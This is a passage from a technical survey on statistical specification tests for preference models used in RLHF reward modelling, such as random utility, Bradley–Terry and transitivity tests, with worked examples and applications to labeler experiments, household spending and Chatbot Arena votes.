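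At least 95% of the pairs in LFQA-HP-1M cannot form a cycle, because they come from SHP-2, a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. LFQA-HP-1M has 1.3 million pairs for about 300,000 questions, so many questions must have more than two answers, and some sets of three answers will have all three pairs compared. But SHP-2 counts comment A as preferred to comment B if A was posted later and still has a higher score. A cycle of three comments would need each to have a higher score than the next and the last to have a higher score than the first, which is impossible. The rule also gives only the preferred comment in each pair, not the share of people who chose it.

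### Training labelers to fit the model

A developer could try to get people to choose the way a model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They taught subjects these rewards, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

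The target was one of three rules. Under partial return, people prefer the path that collects more reward. Under regret, they prefer the one with fewer bad decisions. Under change in expected return, they consider both the reward collected and how good the vehicle's prospects are at the end. The last two rules are equivalent unless chance affects where the vehicle goes. The table gives the effect on how well the target rule predicted people's choices, relative to a control group.

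| Intervention | Target rule | Subjects (treated/control) | Shift towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number beside each path | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| | Regret | 43/42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Teach the rule in the same game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| | Regret | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Teach the rule, then switch to another game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
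| | Regret | 10/10 | No |
| Change only the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| | Regret | 9/9 | Not significant |
| Change only the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Not significant |
| | Regret | 10/10 | Not significant |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people towards partial return. In the game with chance, asking which path they would prefer to start with was meant to encourage the third rule, but the only significant shift was towards regret. The significance tests compare individual judgments, and most groups had only nine or ten people, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

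Choices that conformed more closely to the preference model usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained to follow partial return did so, but the rewards inferred from their choices produced near-optimal driving less often than those inferred from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards under partial return.

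One objection is that the training changes the judgments it is supposed to help measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how people express preferences, not their underlying reward function. That is plausible in the game, where the experimenters had taught everyone the rewards, but much harder to defend when labelers judge whether an answer is harmful or fair. Ghafouri and colleagues review evidence that people often construct such preferences while answering. If so, there may be no fixed reward function that the training could preserve.

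If a developer trains labelers to follow a choice model and the model then passes a specification test, the result shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence about whether the model describes the system's users, who have had no such training. Clearer instructions are still worthwhile where the task has an agreed standard, such as factual accuracy. An untrained control group, like the one in these experiments, would show how much the instructions had changed the answers.

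### A design checklist

A developer need not collect all training data this way. A separate set of prompts is enough, with the following features:

- Labelers compare every pair among at least three responses to a prompt, and preferably four or more. The responses differ on matters where labelers might disagree.
- Each pair gets many labels, from people whom the researcher assigns at random.
- Some labelers judge all sides of a triangle, and some see the same pair again in a later session.
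- Each pair appears in both orders, and some labelers also choose from larger menus of the same responses.
- A random half of the labelers have a "no preference" button.
- The stored data include every raw label, with the labeler's identifier, the menu, the order, the time and the exact instructions, even if training uses only a filtered version.

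## Testing whether any reward function fits, without assuming a noise distribution

The tests in this section check whether the violations in a sample are too large to be due to chance, without assuming that labelers' errors follow any particular distribution, such as the logistic.

### A cycle in 50 labels per pair

Suppose 50 people compare A with B, another 50 compare B with C, and another 50 compare C with A. A beats B in 80% of the choices, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. These shares sum to 2.2, and by the triangle condition no population of rankings can have a sum above 2. The p-value is the chance that a population with a true sum of exactly 2 would produce a sample sum of 2.2 or more. Because the three groups are separate, their sampling variances add up:

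$$z=\frac{2.2-2}{\sqrt{(0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.3+0.7\times0.3)/50}}=\frac{0.2}{0.1077}=1.86 .$$

This gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, so a test at the 5% level rejects random utility. With only 20 labels per pair, the same shares give a p-value of about 0.12. If 80%, 70% and 70% were the true population shares, the test would reject 32% of the time with 20 labels per pair, 58% with 50 and 84% with 100.

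The triangle condition also requires the sum to be at least 1, and a cycle in the opposite direction would violate this limit. The researcher can check both limits without doubling the p-value. If the true sum is near 2, the sample sum will almost never fall below 1 by chance, so the second check adds practically no false rejections.

The calculation changes if the same 50 people label all three pairs, because one person's answers may be related. The researcher should then count how many of the three cyclic statements each labeler agreed with, and compute the standard error from those counts. The same shares can therefore give different p-values. Suppose 10 labelers agree with all three statements and the other 40 agree with exactly two. The shares can still be 80%, 70% and 70%, but the counts vary so little that the p-value falls to 0.0002. If instead 35 labelers agree with all three, 5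 agree only that A beats B, and 10 agree with none, the shares are the same but the counts vary more, and the p-value is 0.13.

In the second case, 45 of the 50 labelers answered in a circle, but the pooled test gives little evidence against random utility because circles in opposite directions cancel out. The individual answers are far more informative. A labeler with one fixed ranking and no errors never answers in a circle, and labelers who draw a fresh ranking for every question, independently of their earlier answers, answer in a circle at most a third of the time on average.

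### Adding up the violations

With ten responses there are 120 triangles, and separate tests of size 5% could produce several false alarms. Many models also involve an unknown quantity, such as a reward function, and they fail only if every possible value of it conflicts with the data. Econometricians handle both complications with a criterion function. They write each restriction as an average that should not be negative, $m_j(\theta)\ge 0$, where $\theta$ is a candidate value of the unknown. The sample criterion function is commonly

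$$Q_n(\theta)=n\sum_j\left[\min\left(0,\ \frac{\bar m_j(\theta)}{\hat\sigma_j(\theta)}\right)\right]^2 .$$

Here $\bar m_j$ is the sample average, $\hat\sigma_j$ its estimated standard deviation per observation and $n$ the sample size. Each restriction that fails in the sample adds the square of its violation, measured in standard errors, and the rest add nothing. The corresponding population function is zero for every $\theta$ in the identified set and positive for all other values, so the set is empty if the function's lowest value is above zero.

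In the cyclic example there is no unknown and only one restriction that matters, so the criterion is $1.86^2$, or about 3.4. The critical value for a test of size 5% is $1.645^2$, or 2.7.

### Restrictions that almost bind

Critical values are harder to find with several restrictions, because they depend on how many restrictions hold with equality in the population. A restriction that holds with equality fails in about half of all samples and adds noise to the criterion, while one that holds by a wide margin almost never fails. If the sampling errors are independent, the critical value is 2.7 when one restriction holds with equality, 4.2 when two do and 11.8 when ten do.

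The researcher does not know which restrictions bind. A restriction that holds in the sample by one standard error may bind in the population or hold with a little slack. More data do not remove this uncertainty, because at any sample size some amounts of slack are too small to distinguish from zero.

Assuming that every restriction binds can make the test too conservative. If only one of ten binds, that one would have to fail by 3.4 standard errors before the test rejected, instead of 1.6. Ignoring every restriction that happens to hold in the sample makes the test reject true models too often, because some of those restrictions would fail in other samples and the critical value is therefore too low.

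Andrews and Soares proposed a compromise in 2010, called generalised moment selection. The researcher drops a restriction only if it holds by a wide margin, and treats the rest as binding. The margin grows slowly with the sample size $n$, and a common choice is $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors, which is 2.5 standard errors for 600 observations.

### Rejecting when the confidence set is empty

A confidence set contains every value of $\theta$ whose criterion is no larger than the critical value for that $\theta$. One way to test the model is to reject it when this set is empty. Bugni, Canay and Shi (2014), in *Specification Tests for Partially Identified Models Defined by Moment Inequalities*, call this the by-product test because it needs only the confidence set. It does not reject true models too often, but it can fail to reject false models that a better test would reject.

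The two teams from the first section, who chose A over B 60% and 95% of the time, illustrate why. The first team's choices imply that the share who truly prefer A is at most 60%, and the second team's imply that it is at least 65%. With 600 labels from each team, the criterion is lowest at a share of about 64%, which slightly violates both limits. Its value there is 5.2, above the critical value of 4.2, so the confidence set is empty and the by-product test rejects.

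Suppose the same model also covers a second prompt, where a single team compares D with E. This adds a second unknown, the share who truly prefer D, which can lie anywhere in an interval 30 points wide. The second prompt is consistent with the model. But if the candidate share for D is at the edge of its interval, a third restriction almost binds, and the critical value rises to 5.4. The criterion is still 5.2, so that combination of values stays in the confidence set and the by-product test no longer rejects, even though the evidence about the two teams has not changed.

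Bugni and colleagues compare the lowest value of the criterion with a single critical value. To find the critical value, they simulate the sampling noise at every $\theta$ that fits the sample best and keep the lowest criterion across these $\theta$ in each simulated sample. The researcher can then pick a share for D in the middle of its interval, where the third restriction is far from binding, so the critical value is 4.2 and the test rejects. If the sample shares above were the population shares, this test would reject 59% of the time and the by-product test 48%.

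They prove that their test never has less power than the by-product test and has more power against some false models. They also offer a simpler version that reuses the confidence set's critical values and takes almost no extra computation. They recommend the simpler version for routine checks and the simulated one when the model's validity is itself a serious question.

The improved test is still conservative. A direct test of whether the two teams' intervals overlap needs a critical value of only 2.7 and would reject 74% of the time. The general method guarantees a false rejection rate of at most 5% in large samples, but the actual rate can be well below that. A direct test is better when the researcher can work out by hand exactly which restrictions conflict, but this is rarely possible in larger problems.

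### Kitamura and Stoye's test of random utility

For random utility, even listing the restrictions becomes impractical. Eight responses produce hundreds of millions of inequalities but only 40,320 rankings, so Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, work with the rankings. They designed their test for consumer spending but note that it also applies to choices between pairs.

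The first step is to list every rational pattern of choices as a column of a matrix. With three responses, the columns below are the rankings ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA, in that order:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&1&0&1\\1&0&1&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1\\1&1&1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{matrix}A\succ B\\B\succ A\\B\succ C\\C\succ B\\C\succ A\\A\succ C\end{matrix}$$

Someone who ranks the responses ABC chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, so the first column has ones in those three rows. The two circular patterns are missing because no ranking produces them.

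The researcher then looks for non-negative weights $\nu$ on the rankings that bring the predicted shares $M\nu$ as close as possible to the sample shares $\hat p$. The test statistic is the squared distance that remains, multiplied by the total number of labels:

$$J_N=N\min_{\nu\ge 0}\lVert \hat p-M\nu\rVert^2 .$$

If some mixture of rankings fits the sample exactly, the statistic is zero and the test cannot reject. For the shares of 80%, 70% and 70%, the best weights are 0.38 on ABC, 0.28 on BCA and 0.38 on CAB. They predict 0.76 for A over B, 0.66 for B over C and 0.66 for C over A. The squared distance is 0.024, so with 150 labels the statistic is 3.6. The weights sum to 1.04 because Kitamura and Stoye don't require them to sum to one. Weights that fit exactly sum to one anyway, and leaving out the requirement gives the set a shape for which they can prove that the test works.

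The critical value comes from a bootstrap, which simulates sampling error by resampling the original labels with replacement. The bootstrap has to simulate what would happen if the model were true, so it cannot be centred on the sample shares, which no mixture of rankings fits. Centring it on the closest mixture would cause the problem described above when restrictions almost bind. The researcher cannot use generalised moment selection either, because there is no list of restrictions to select from.

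Kitamura and Stoye solve this by tightening the model slightly, requiring every ranking to have a weight of at least $\tau/H$, where $H$ is the number of rankings and $\tau$ shrinks as the sample grows. They suggest $\tau=\sqrt{\log n/n}$ when the shares are simple sample proportions, where $n$ is the smallest number of labels on any pair. With 50 labels per pair, $\tau$ is 0.28, so each of the six rankings must have a weight of at least 4.7%.

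Spreading a weight of 0.28 evenly over all rankings has the same effect as reserving it for people who toss a coin on every pair. The cyclic shares of coin-tossers sum to 1.5, so if the weights sum to one, the upper limit falls from 2 to $0.28\times1.5+0.72\times2=1.86$. A sample sum of 1.95 satisfies the original limit by about half a standard error but exceeds the new one. After tightening, the closest mixture therefore lies exactly on the new limit, and the bootstrap treats the restriction as binding. A sample sum of 1.7 satisfies both limits, so tightening doesn't change it.

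The remaining steps are mechanical:

1. Find the mixture that satisfies the tightened requirement and comes closest to the sample shares.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and record how much its shares differ from the original sample shares.
3. Add those differences to the tightened mixture, and compute the distance from the result to the tightened set.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the proportion of bootstrap statistics at least as large as the original one.

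In the cyclic example, only one restriction is close to binding, so the p-value should be close to the 0.03 from the simple calculation. The method is worth the extra work when many restrictions may be close to binding at once.

Kitamura and Stoye simulated the test on choices from three overlapping budgets. In one population, a restriction involving all three budgets failed by 10 percentage points, while every restriction on two budgets held. The test rejected the model 33% of the time with 100 observations per budget, 86% with 500 and 98% with 1,000. An earlier test by Kawaguchi, which uses only some of the model's implications, would not detect this violation even in very large samples. This illustrates Molinari's warning that outer sets make a false model harder to detect. When three restrictions held with equality, the test rejected the model between 4% and 7% of the time, close to the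 intended 5%. Without the tightening, it rejected too often.

### Household spending in Britain

They then applied the test to 26,341 observations from the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, using households with a car and at least one child. Each year's prices and median spending define a budget, and the researchers estimated how households would divide that budget among three to five groups of goods. A household contradicts itself if, for example, it could have afforded its 1988 purchases in 1991 with money to spare, and its 1991 purchases in 1988 with money to spare. Its 1991 choice would then show that it preferred the 1991 purchases, and its 1988 choice would show the opposite. The test checks whether any population of consistent households could have produced the estimated choices, however much their tastes differed.

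Kitamura and Stoye ran the test on 75 combinations of years and goods. In 67 of them, no population of consistent households fitted the estimates exactly. But none of the violations was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.13.

They trace many of the violations to budgets that are nearly the same. In one example, two shares had to sum to at most 1: the share of households whose 1988 choices were affordable in 1991 with money to spare, and the share whose 1991 choices were affordable in 1988 with money to spare. The estimated sum was 1.006. When two budgets differ only slightly, the true sum will be just below 1, so small errors can easily push the estimate above 1. With seven or eight overlapping budgets, this can happen in many places.

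The same thing can happen with language-model responses. Let B′ be a copy of B with a typo, and suppose everyone prefers B to B′. If 40% of people prefer A to B and 41% prefer A to B′, the shares for A over B, B over B′ and B′ over A sum to 1.99. These preferences are consistent, but with 100 labels per pair the sample sum will exceed 2 about 44% of the time. Simply counting the triangles that fail would make such labelers look irrational.

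The British result is not strong evidence that households are consistent. The paper acknowledges that so many statistically insignificant violations raise a concern about the test's power, but it cites the simulations and a study by Hubner in which the same method did reject. The household data are compatible with random utility, but they may also be compatible with moderate departures from it.

### Labelers who answer several questions

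Kitamura and Stoye assume a separate random sample for each menu, but developers usually ask each labeler many questions, which breaks this assumption. Si measures the distance to the set of permitted shares in a similar way but allows the same people to judge several pairs, or the same pair repeatedly. Si's test requires the questions people receive to be unrelated to their preferences, which random assignment ensures.

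Si obtains critical values using the numerical delta method of Hong and Li. The researcher uses the bootstrap to draw a random error in the estimated shares, moves the sample shares a small step in the direction of that error, measures how much the distance to the permitted set changes, and divides by the size of the step. Repeating this for many errors gives the distribution of the test statistic. The step must shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error does.

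Si simulated 100 people who each answered 10 questions about three options, with a population sum of 2.12. The test rejected 76% of the time when people made a fresh decision each time a question came up again, and 59% when they always repeated their first answer. With a population sum of exactly 2, the rejection rate was about 5% in both cases. Repeating answers therefore reduces the test's power but doesn't invalidate the test.

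### How large a problem the test can handle

The largest matrix in the British application had 336,467 columns. Kitamura and Stoye built it with an algorithm that adds one budget at a time and drops a partial pattern as soon as it contains a contradiction, so it never checks the patterns that extend it. With eight budgets, this reduces the worst-case number of checks from about $7.2\times10^{16}$ to $2.1\times10^{13}$. A matrix took up to an hour to compute, and each test statistic took about five seconds on a laptop. The complete results took a few days on a computing cluster.

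Rankings of many responses are harder to handle. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* uses an experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck with 27 options and 79 pairs, and its authors knew of no feasible way in 2023 to apply Kitamura and Stoye's approach to data of that size. There are about $10^{28}$ rankings of 27 options. Column generation searches for the closest mixture without listing them all, by adding useful rankings one at a time. The tightened version doesn't need the full list either. It gives weight to every ranking, but for pairwise choices those weights together produce the coin-tossers' 50% shares, which the researcher can enter directly. However, the bootstrap repeats the whole computation hundreds of times, and even one run can be slow.

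A developer who designs the data collection can avoid most of this by testing a few responses at a time. Five responses have only 120 rankings, so the full matrix is small. However, the test can miss inconsistencies that appear only across larger groups of responses.

### Single-reward models and weak transitivity

The methods of Kitamura and Stoye and of Si rely on convexity. A set of choice shares is convex if the average of any two members is also a member. The set of choice shares consistent with random utility is convex because combining two populations of rankings gives another population of rankings.

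Weak stochastic transitivity is not a convex condition, so two people can each satisfy it while the average of their choice probabilities violates it. In an example from Si, one person chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 40% and A over C 10%, which fits the ranking CAB. Another chooses A over B 40% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 10%, which fits BCA. The averages are 65%, 65% and 10%, so majorities favor A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. Strong and moderate transitivity are not convex either, nor are single-reward models with an unknown increasing link function.

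The permitted shares in such models form separate pieces, one or more for each ranking. Within a piece for weak transitivity, every share must be on the correct side of 50%. A uniformly valid test keeps its false rejection rate near 5% wherever in the set the true shares lie, and Si calls finding such tests for models of this kind an open challenge. A researcher can still easily construct a cautious test by testing each ranking separately and rejecting the model only if every ranking is rejected. If the model is true, one of the rankings is correct, and a valid test rejects that one at most 5% of the time. The p-value for the whole model is the largest of the p-values for the rankings.

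This gives a simple test of whether any single reward function fits, whatever the link function. Suppose a sample has 100 labels per pair, and A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%. Only the ranking ABC agrees with all three majorities. Each of the other five rankings contradicts at least one 70% majority, which is four standard errors from an even split. Under ABC, A's share against C must be at least as large as each of the other two shares, and therefore their average. The observed share is 10 percentage points below that average, with a standard error of 5.9 points, which gives a p-value of 0.04. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects every single-reward model with one increasing link function.

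The test of weak transitivity rejects only if every majority in a cycle is significantly above 50%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the ranking ABC contradicts only the last majority, BCA only the first and CAB only the second, so a ranking still fits if any one of the three majorities could be due to chance. When the true shares are 60% each, the test rejects about a quarter of the time with 100 labels per pair and 70% of the time with 200.

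The false rejection rate also varies widely. If labelers are indifferent between all three responses, the test finds a significant cycle in only about 1 sample in 4,000. If two true shares are 90% and the third is exactly 50%, the rate is about 1 in 20. A less cautious test would have to use the data to distinguish between these situations, but the amount of room in each restriction can't be reliably estimated from a sample.

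Sampling error is less of a problem when the labeler is a language model whose exact choice probabilities are available. Wasson and colleagues could therefore check weak transitivity without a significance test, and they found that it held in 36 of their 60 sets of moral choices.

Si also derives a convex alternative for people, under which the pooled shares must be consistent with a population in which each person satisfies weak transitivity. For three responses, the cyclic shares must sum to between 0.5 and 2.5. The existing distance test applies without modification, but the condition is very permissive. Shares of 80%, 70% and 70% satisfy it, even though random utility rules them out.

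## Testing a Bradley–Terry reward model

Bradley–Terry is easier to test than random utility or weak transitivity because it predicts exact choice shares. A developer can test it by hand with three responses, and can test it with more responses by adding up small discrepancies over many pairs.

### Log-odds around a cycle

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal $r(A)-r(B)$. Around a cycle of comparisons, each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

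$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}+\log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}=0 .$$

Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, a researcher can set one response's reward to 0 and find each of the others by adding log-odds along a path of comparisons from that response. Every path to a given response gives the same reward, so these rewards fit every share.

Suppose each pair gets 50 labels, and A beats B in 70% of choices, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 40%. The log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and −0.41, which sum to 1.29. The sampling variance of the log-odds for a share $p$ is roughly $1/(kp(1-p))$ with $k$ labels, so

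$$z=\frac{1.29}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{0.21}+\frac{1}{0.21}+\frac{1}{0.24}\right)/50}}=\frac{1.29}{0.523}=2.46 .$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.014, so a test of size 5% rejects Bradley–Terry. With 20 labels per pair, the p-value would be about 0.12. A population of consistent labelers can produce these shares (70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C), so the rejection is not evidence that any labeler contradicted themselves.

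Bradley–Terry places $m-(n-1)$ restrictions on $m$ pairs among $n$ responses, and checking one cycle for each restriction is enough. A likelihood ratio test checks them all at once. The researcher fits Bradley–Terry and a second model with a separate choice probability for each pair, then doubles the difference in log-likelihood. If Bradley–Terry is true and each pair has many labels, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-(n-1)$ degrees of freedom. In the example, the test gives a p-value of 0.013.

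Combining prompts makes the test much more powerful. If the shares above were the population shares, a test on one prompt with 20 labels per pair would reject the model only about a third of the time. With ten prompts that each had a violation of this size, a test based on the sum of the ten squared z-scores would reject it about 95% of the time. The violations can be in different directions, because squaring removes the sign.

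Some datasets satisfy the condition regardless of what people prefer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry always fits if the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources. Suppose a developer labels every answer from a strong model as preferred to every answer from a weak one, without anyone comparing the answers. The strong model writes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the weak one 20%, 30% and 50%. Then A is labeled better than B 2.5 times as often as the reverse, and so is B over C. A is labeled better than C 6.25 times as often as the reverse, which is $2.5^2$, so the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to zero.

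### Makur and Singh's tests

The sample log-odds are infinite if all the labels on a pair agree, which is more likely when labels are scarce. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) instead uses the share of labels favoring each option. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to any link function $F$ that the researcher specifies in advance, subject to some smoothness conditions.

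It measures how far the true shares are from the closest single-reward model with that link:

$$\varepsilon=\frac1n\,\min_r\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}\big(p_{ij}-F(r_i-r_j)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the sum covers the pairs that labelers compared, in both orders. In the three-response example, the closest Bradley–Terry model misses each share by about 10 percentage points, and the separation $\varepsilon$ is 0.079.

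The obvious way to estimate this distance is to square the gap between each sample share and the model's prediction. But sampling error makes the squared gaps positive on average even if the model is true. The test statistic corrects for this:

$$T=\sum_{i\neq j}\left[\frac{Z_{ij}(Z_{ij}-1)}{k(k-1)}-2\hat F_{ij}\frac{Z_{ij}}{k}+\hat F_{ij}^2\right].$$

Here $Z_{ij}$ is the number of the $k$ labels that favour $i$ over $j$, and $\hat F_{ij}$ is the share that the fitted model predicts. The first term is the proportion of pairs of labels in which both favour $i$. It estimates $p_{ij}^2$ without bias, whereas the squared sample share is too large on average. If the model predicts 60% and 7 out of 10 labels favour $i$, the squared gap is 0.01 but the corrected term is −0.013, so a gap of this size with only 10 labels is no evidence against the model. If 35 out of 50 labels favour $i$, the gap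 is the same but the corrected term is 0.006. The researcher estimates the rewards from half of the labels and computes $T$ from the other half, so that the errors in the two halves are independent.

How large must a violation be before a test can reliably detect it? Makur and Singh define the critical threshold as the smallest separation at which some test can keep its two worst-case error rates, for true and for false models, to a sum of at most one half. They call their analysis minimax because it looks for the test with the best worst case. If labelers compare every pair, the threshold shrinks in proportion to

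$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}},$$

and no test can improve on this rate. Quadrupling the labels per pair therefore halves the threshold. Quadrupling the number of responses also halves it, but it requires about 16 times as many labels, since there are about 16 times as many pairs. With only three or four responses to a prompt, a researcher has to rely on many labels per pair or many prompts.

Makur and Singh prove that their test achieves the same rate when labelers compare only some of the pairs, for example a single long cycle. But the guarantee is weaker when few pairs are compared, because they still divide the separation by $n$. If each response is compared with only $d$ others, a separation of $1/\sqrt{nk}$ corresponds to an average miss of about $1/\sqrt{dk}$ per pair, which does not shrink as responses are added. For a single cycle, they prove only that no test beats $1/\sqrt{n^2k}$, so a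 better test may exist.

Makur and Singh also show that the test works when the comparisons split into unconnected groups. Reward-model data has this structure, since each prompt's responses form a separate group. The researcher cannot compare rewards across prompts, but can still test whether the model fits all the prompts together.

These results give rates but no usable cut-offs. In practice, Makur and Singh generate many Bradley–Terry models with random rewards, simulate data from them with the same number of labels per pair, and set the cut-off at the value of $T$ that 5% of the simulations exceed. This cut-off is right for typical rewards within the chosen range, but does not guarantee a 5% false-rejection rate for every Bradley–Terry model.

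For Bradley–Terry they offer a second method, which follows from the cycle condition. If we draw one label at random from each pair in the example, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A appears with probability $0.7\times0.7\times0.4=19.6\%$, and the reverse cycle with probability $0.3\times0.3\times0.6=5.4\%$. Under Bradley–Terry the two would be equally likely. The researcher can therefore pick cycles at random from the data, reverse them, and recompute $T$ after many reversals. Reversing a cycle leaves each response's number of wins unchanged. The test rejects Bradley–Terry if the original $T$ exceeds 95% of the recomputed values.

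### Cricket, football and Chatbot Arena

Makur and Singh first applied the test to sport. In one-day cricket internationals between eight teams from 1999 to 2017, $T$ exceeded the cut-off for most of the time spans they tried. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which Bradley–Terry leaves out. The model fitted American football better, but only over short periods, probably because teams improve and decline. Labelers could cause both kinds of failure, by favouring whichever response comes first or by changing their standards during a project. A developer who rejects Bradley–Terry should check for both problems before concluding that no reward function fits the labelers' choices.

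The 2025 paper applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, with one score per language model. It started with the five models that had the most data and then added more, repeating the test for each group with different random splits of the votes. With up to about nine models, roughly 10% of the splits exceeded the cut-off. With 21 models, around 60% did. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, gave similar results. Because the splits reuse the same votes, the 60% figure roughly indicates the test's power but isn't equivalent to evidence from 60 separate experiments.

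*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) identifies one source of misfit in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, and votes between different models from one lab are 1.12 times as decisive. The proposed explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. This matters for reward models because developers often collect comparisons between answers from one language model.

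However, Arena votes test scores for whole language models, not rewards for individual answers. Suppose people agree almost unanimously on every prompt, but rank models A, B and C in the order ABC on 60% of prompts, BCA on 10%, CAB on 10% and CBA on 20%. Bradley–Terry could fit each prompt closely. But when the prompts are pooled, A beats B about 70% of the time, B beats C about 70% and A beats C about 60%. Bradley–Terry cannot fit these shares, because the first two imply that A beats C about 84% of the time.

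### Menus of different sizes

If the Gumbel errors behind Bradley–Terry also apply to larger menus, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on the menu. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or Luce's choice axiom. A researcher can test it by showing A and B to some labelers and A, B and C to others, then comparing the log-odds of choosing A over B between the two groups.

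This test can detect violations that pairwise comparisons miss. Let C be a near-copy of A, and suppose that each of the three pairs splits evenly. All the log-odds are zero, so Bradley–Terry fits the pairs perfectly with equal rewards. It predicts that each response will get a third of the choices from the full menu. But if half the labelers like B best and the rest don't care whether they get A or C, B will get 50%, and A and C 25% each. The odds of A against B fall from 1 to 0.5. With 100 labels per menu,

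$$z=\frac{\log 1-\log 0.5}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{50}\right)}}=\frac{0.693}{0.316}=2.19,$$

which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03.

Real violations may be much smaller. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports a test in which language models judged menus of three answers. When the choices were pooled over prompts, near-copies took votes mostly from the answers they resembled, shifting the log-odds by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The effect was weaker within a prompt, so pooling may account for some of it. Detecting a shift of 0.10 with 80% power would take nearly 8,000 labels per menu if the options were about equally popular. Luce calculated that such a test seemed to require thousands of observations, according to *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020).

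Testing every possible menu soon becomes impractical. In the worst case, the number of observations provably must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the combined size of all the menus tested. Going from ten responses to twenty multiplies this bound by about 45 if the test covers every menu, but only about doubles it if the test covers pairs alone. A developer should therefore test the menu sizes that the system will use.

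Seshadri and Ugander also warn against older tests from economics, which estimate the model with and without one option and check whether the estimates change. In simulations by other researchers, these tests often rejected true models even in very large samples, and often failed to reject false ones.

### Why held-out accuracy is not a specification test

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it gives the higher reward to the response a labeler picked, using labels they kept out of training. This measures how well the reward model predicts choices, but it gives little evidence about whether those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

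With the same shares of 70%, 70% and 60%, and equal numbers of labels on each pair, a reward function that ranks A over B over C predicts the majority choice every time, so its expected accuracy is $(70+70+60)/3=66.7\%$. No predictor can do better without knowing more about the labelers. Every reward function with this ranking reaches that maximum, whatever the gaps between the rewards, even though Bradley–Terry is false for these shares. Accuracy can also be low when the model is true. If Bradley–Terry holds and every share is close to 50%, even the true reward function will be right only slightly more than half the time.

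The training loss is more informative because it depends on the predicted shares, not just on which response has the higher reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss has two parts: one that no model can avoid, and one that measures how far the predicted shares are from the true ones. In the example, the best Bradley–Terry model has a loss of 0.652 per label, of which 0.632 is unavoidable. A developer who sees only the 0.652 would need repeated labels on the same pairs to tell how much of it comes from a false model and how much from unpredictable labelers.

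Comparing Bradley–Terry with a more flexible model on held-out data also does not settle whether Bradley–Terry is correct. In the example, with fewer than about eight training labels per pair, the false Bradley–Terry model would predict the true shares more accurately, on average, than the observed shares would. It is wrong by about 10 points per pair, but it has less sampling error because it combines information from all three pairs.

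Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found this pattern in real data. They studied eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena. For most datasets, they estimated scores from one half of the games and added these as extra predictors to a Bradley–Terry model of the other half. They built the extra predictors differently for Arena. If Bradley–Terry were true, the extra predictors would not help. A likelihood ratio test rejected Bradley–Terry in all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for Arena.

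Tang and colleagues then compared Elo, the chess rating system that updates Bradley–Terry scores after each game, with a pairwise method that predicts from each pair's record against each other. Elo predicted better in tennis, with a loss of 0.624 against 0.682, and slightly better in Arena, with 0.661 against 0.662. The pairwise method predicted better in the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors with thousands of games each. They conclude that simple models, even false ones, often predict better when data are sparse. A developer may therefore have good reason to keep using Bradley–Terry after a test rejects it.

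### Asking for amounts instead of choices

The size of a reward difference can be inferred from choices only through a link function. If someone states the difference directly, no link function is needed to test a reward function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) built such a test for language models that judge what a person would want. Instead of using human data, the researchers wrote short descriptions of a user's preferences, and the models answered on that user's behalf.

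The models answered two types of question. In one, the model estimated the most the user would pay for an item, such as a flight. In the other, it was given two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most \$300 for one flight and \$360 for another, and both cost \$250. The second offer is then worth \$60 more to the user, so its price should have to rise by \$60. If the model answers \$20 instead, that is \$40 less than its other two estimates imply.

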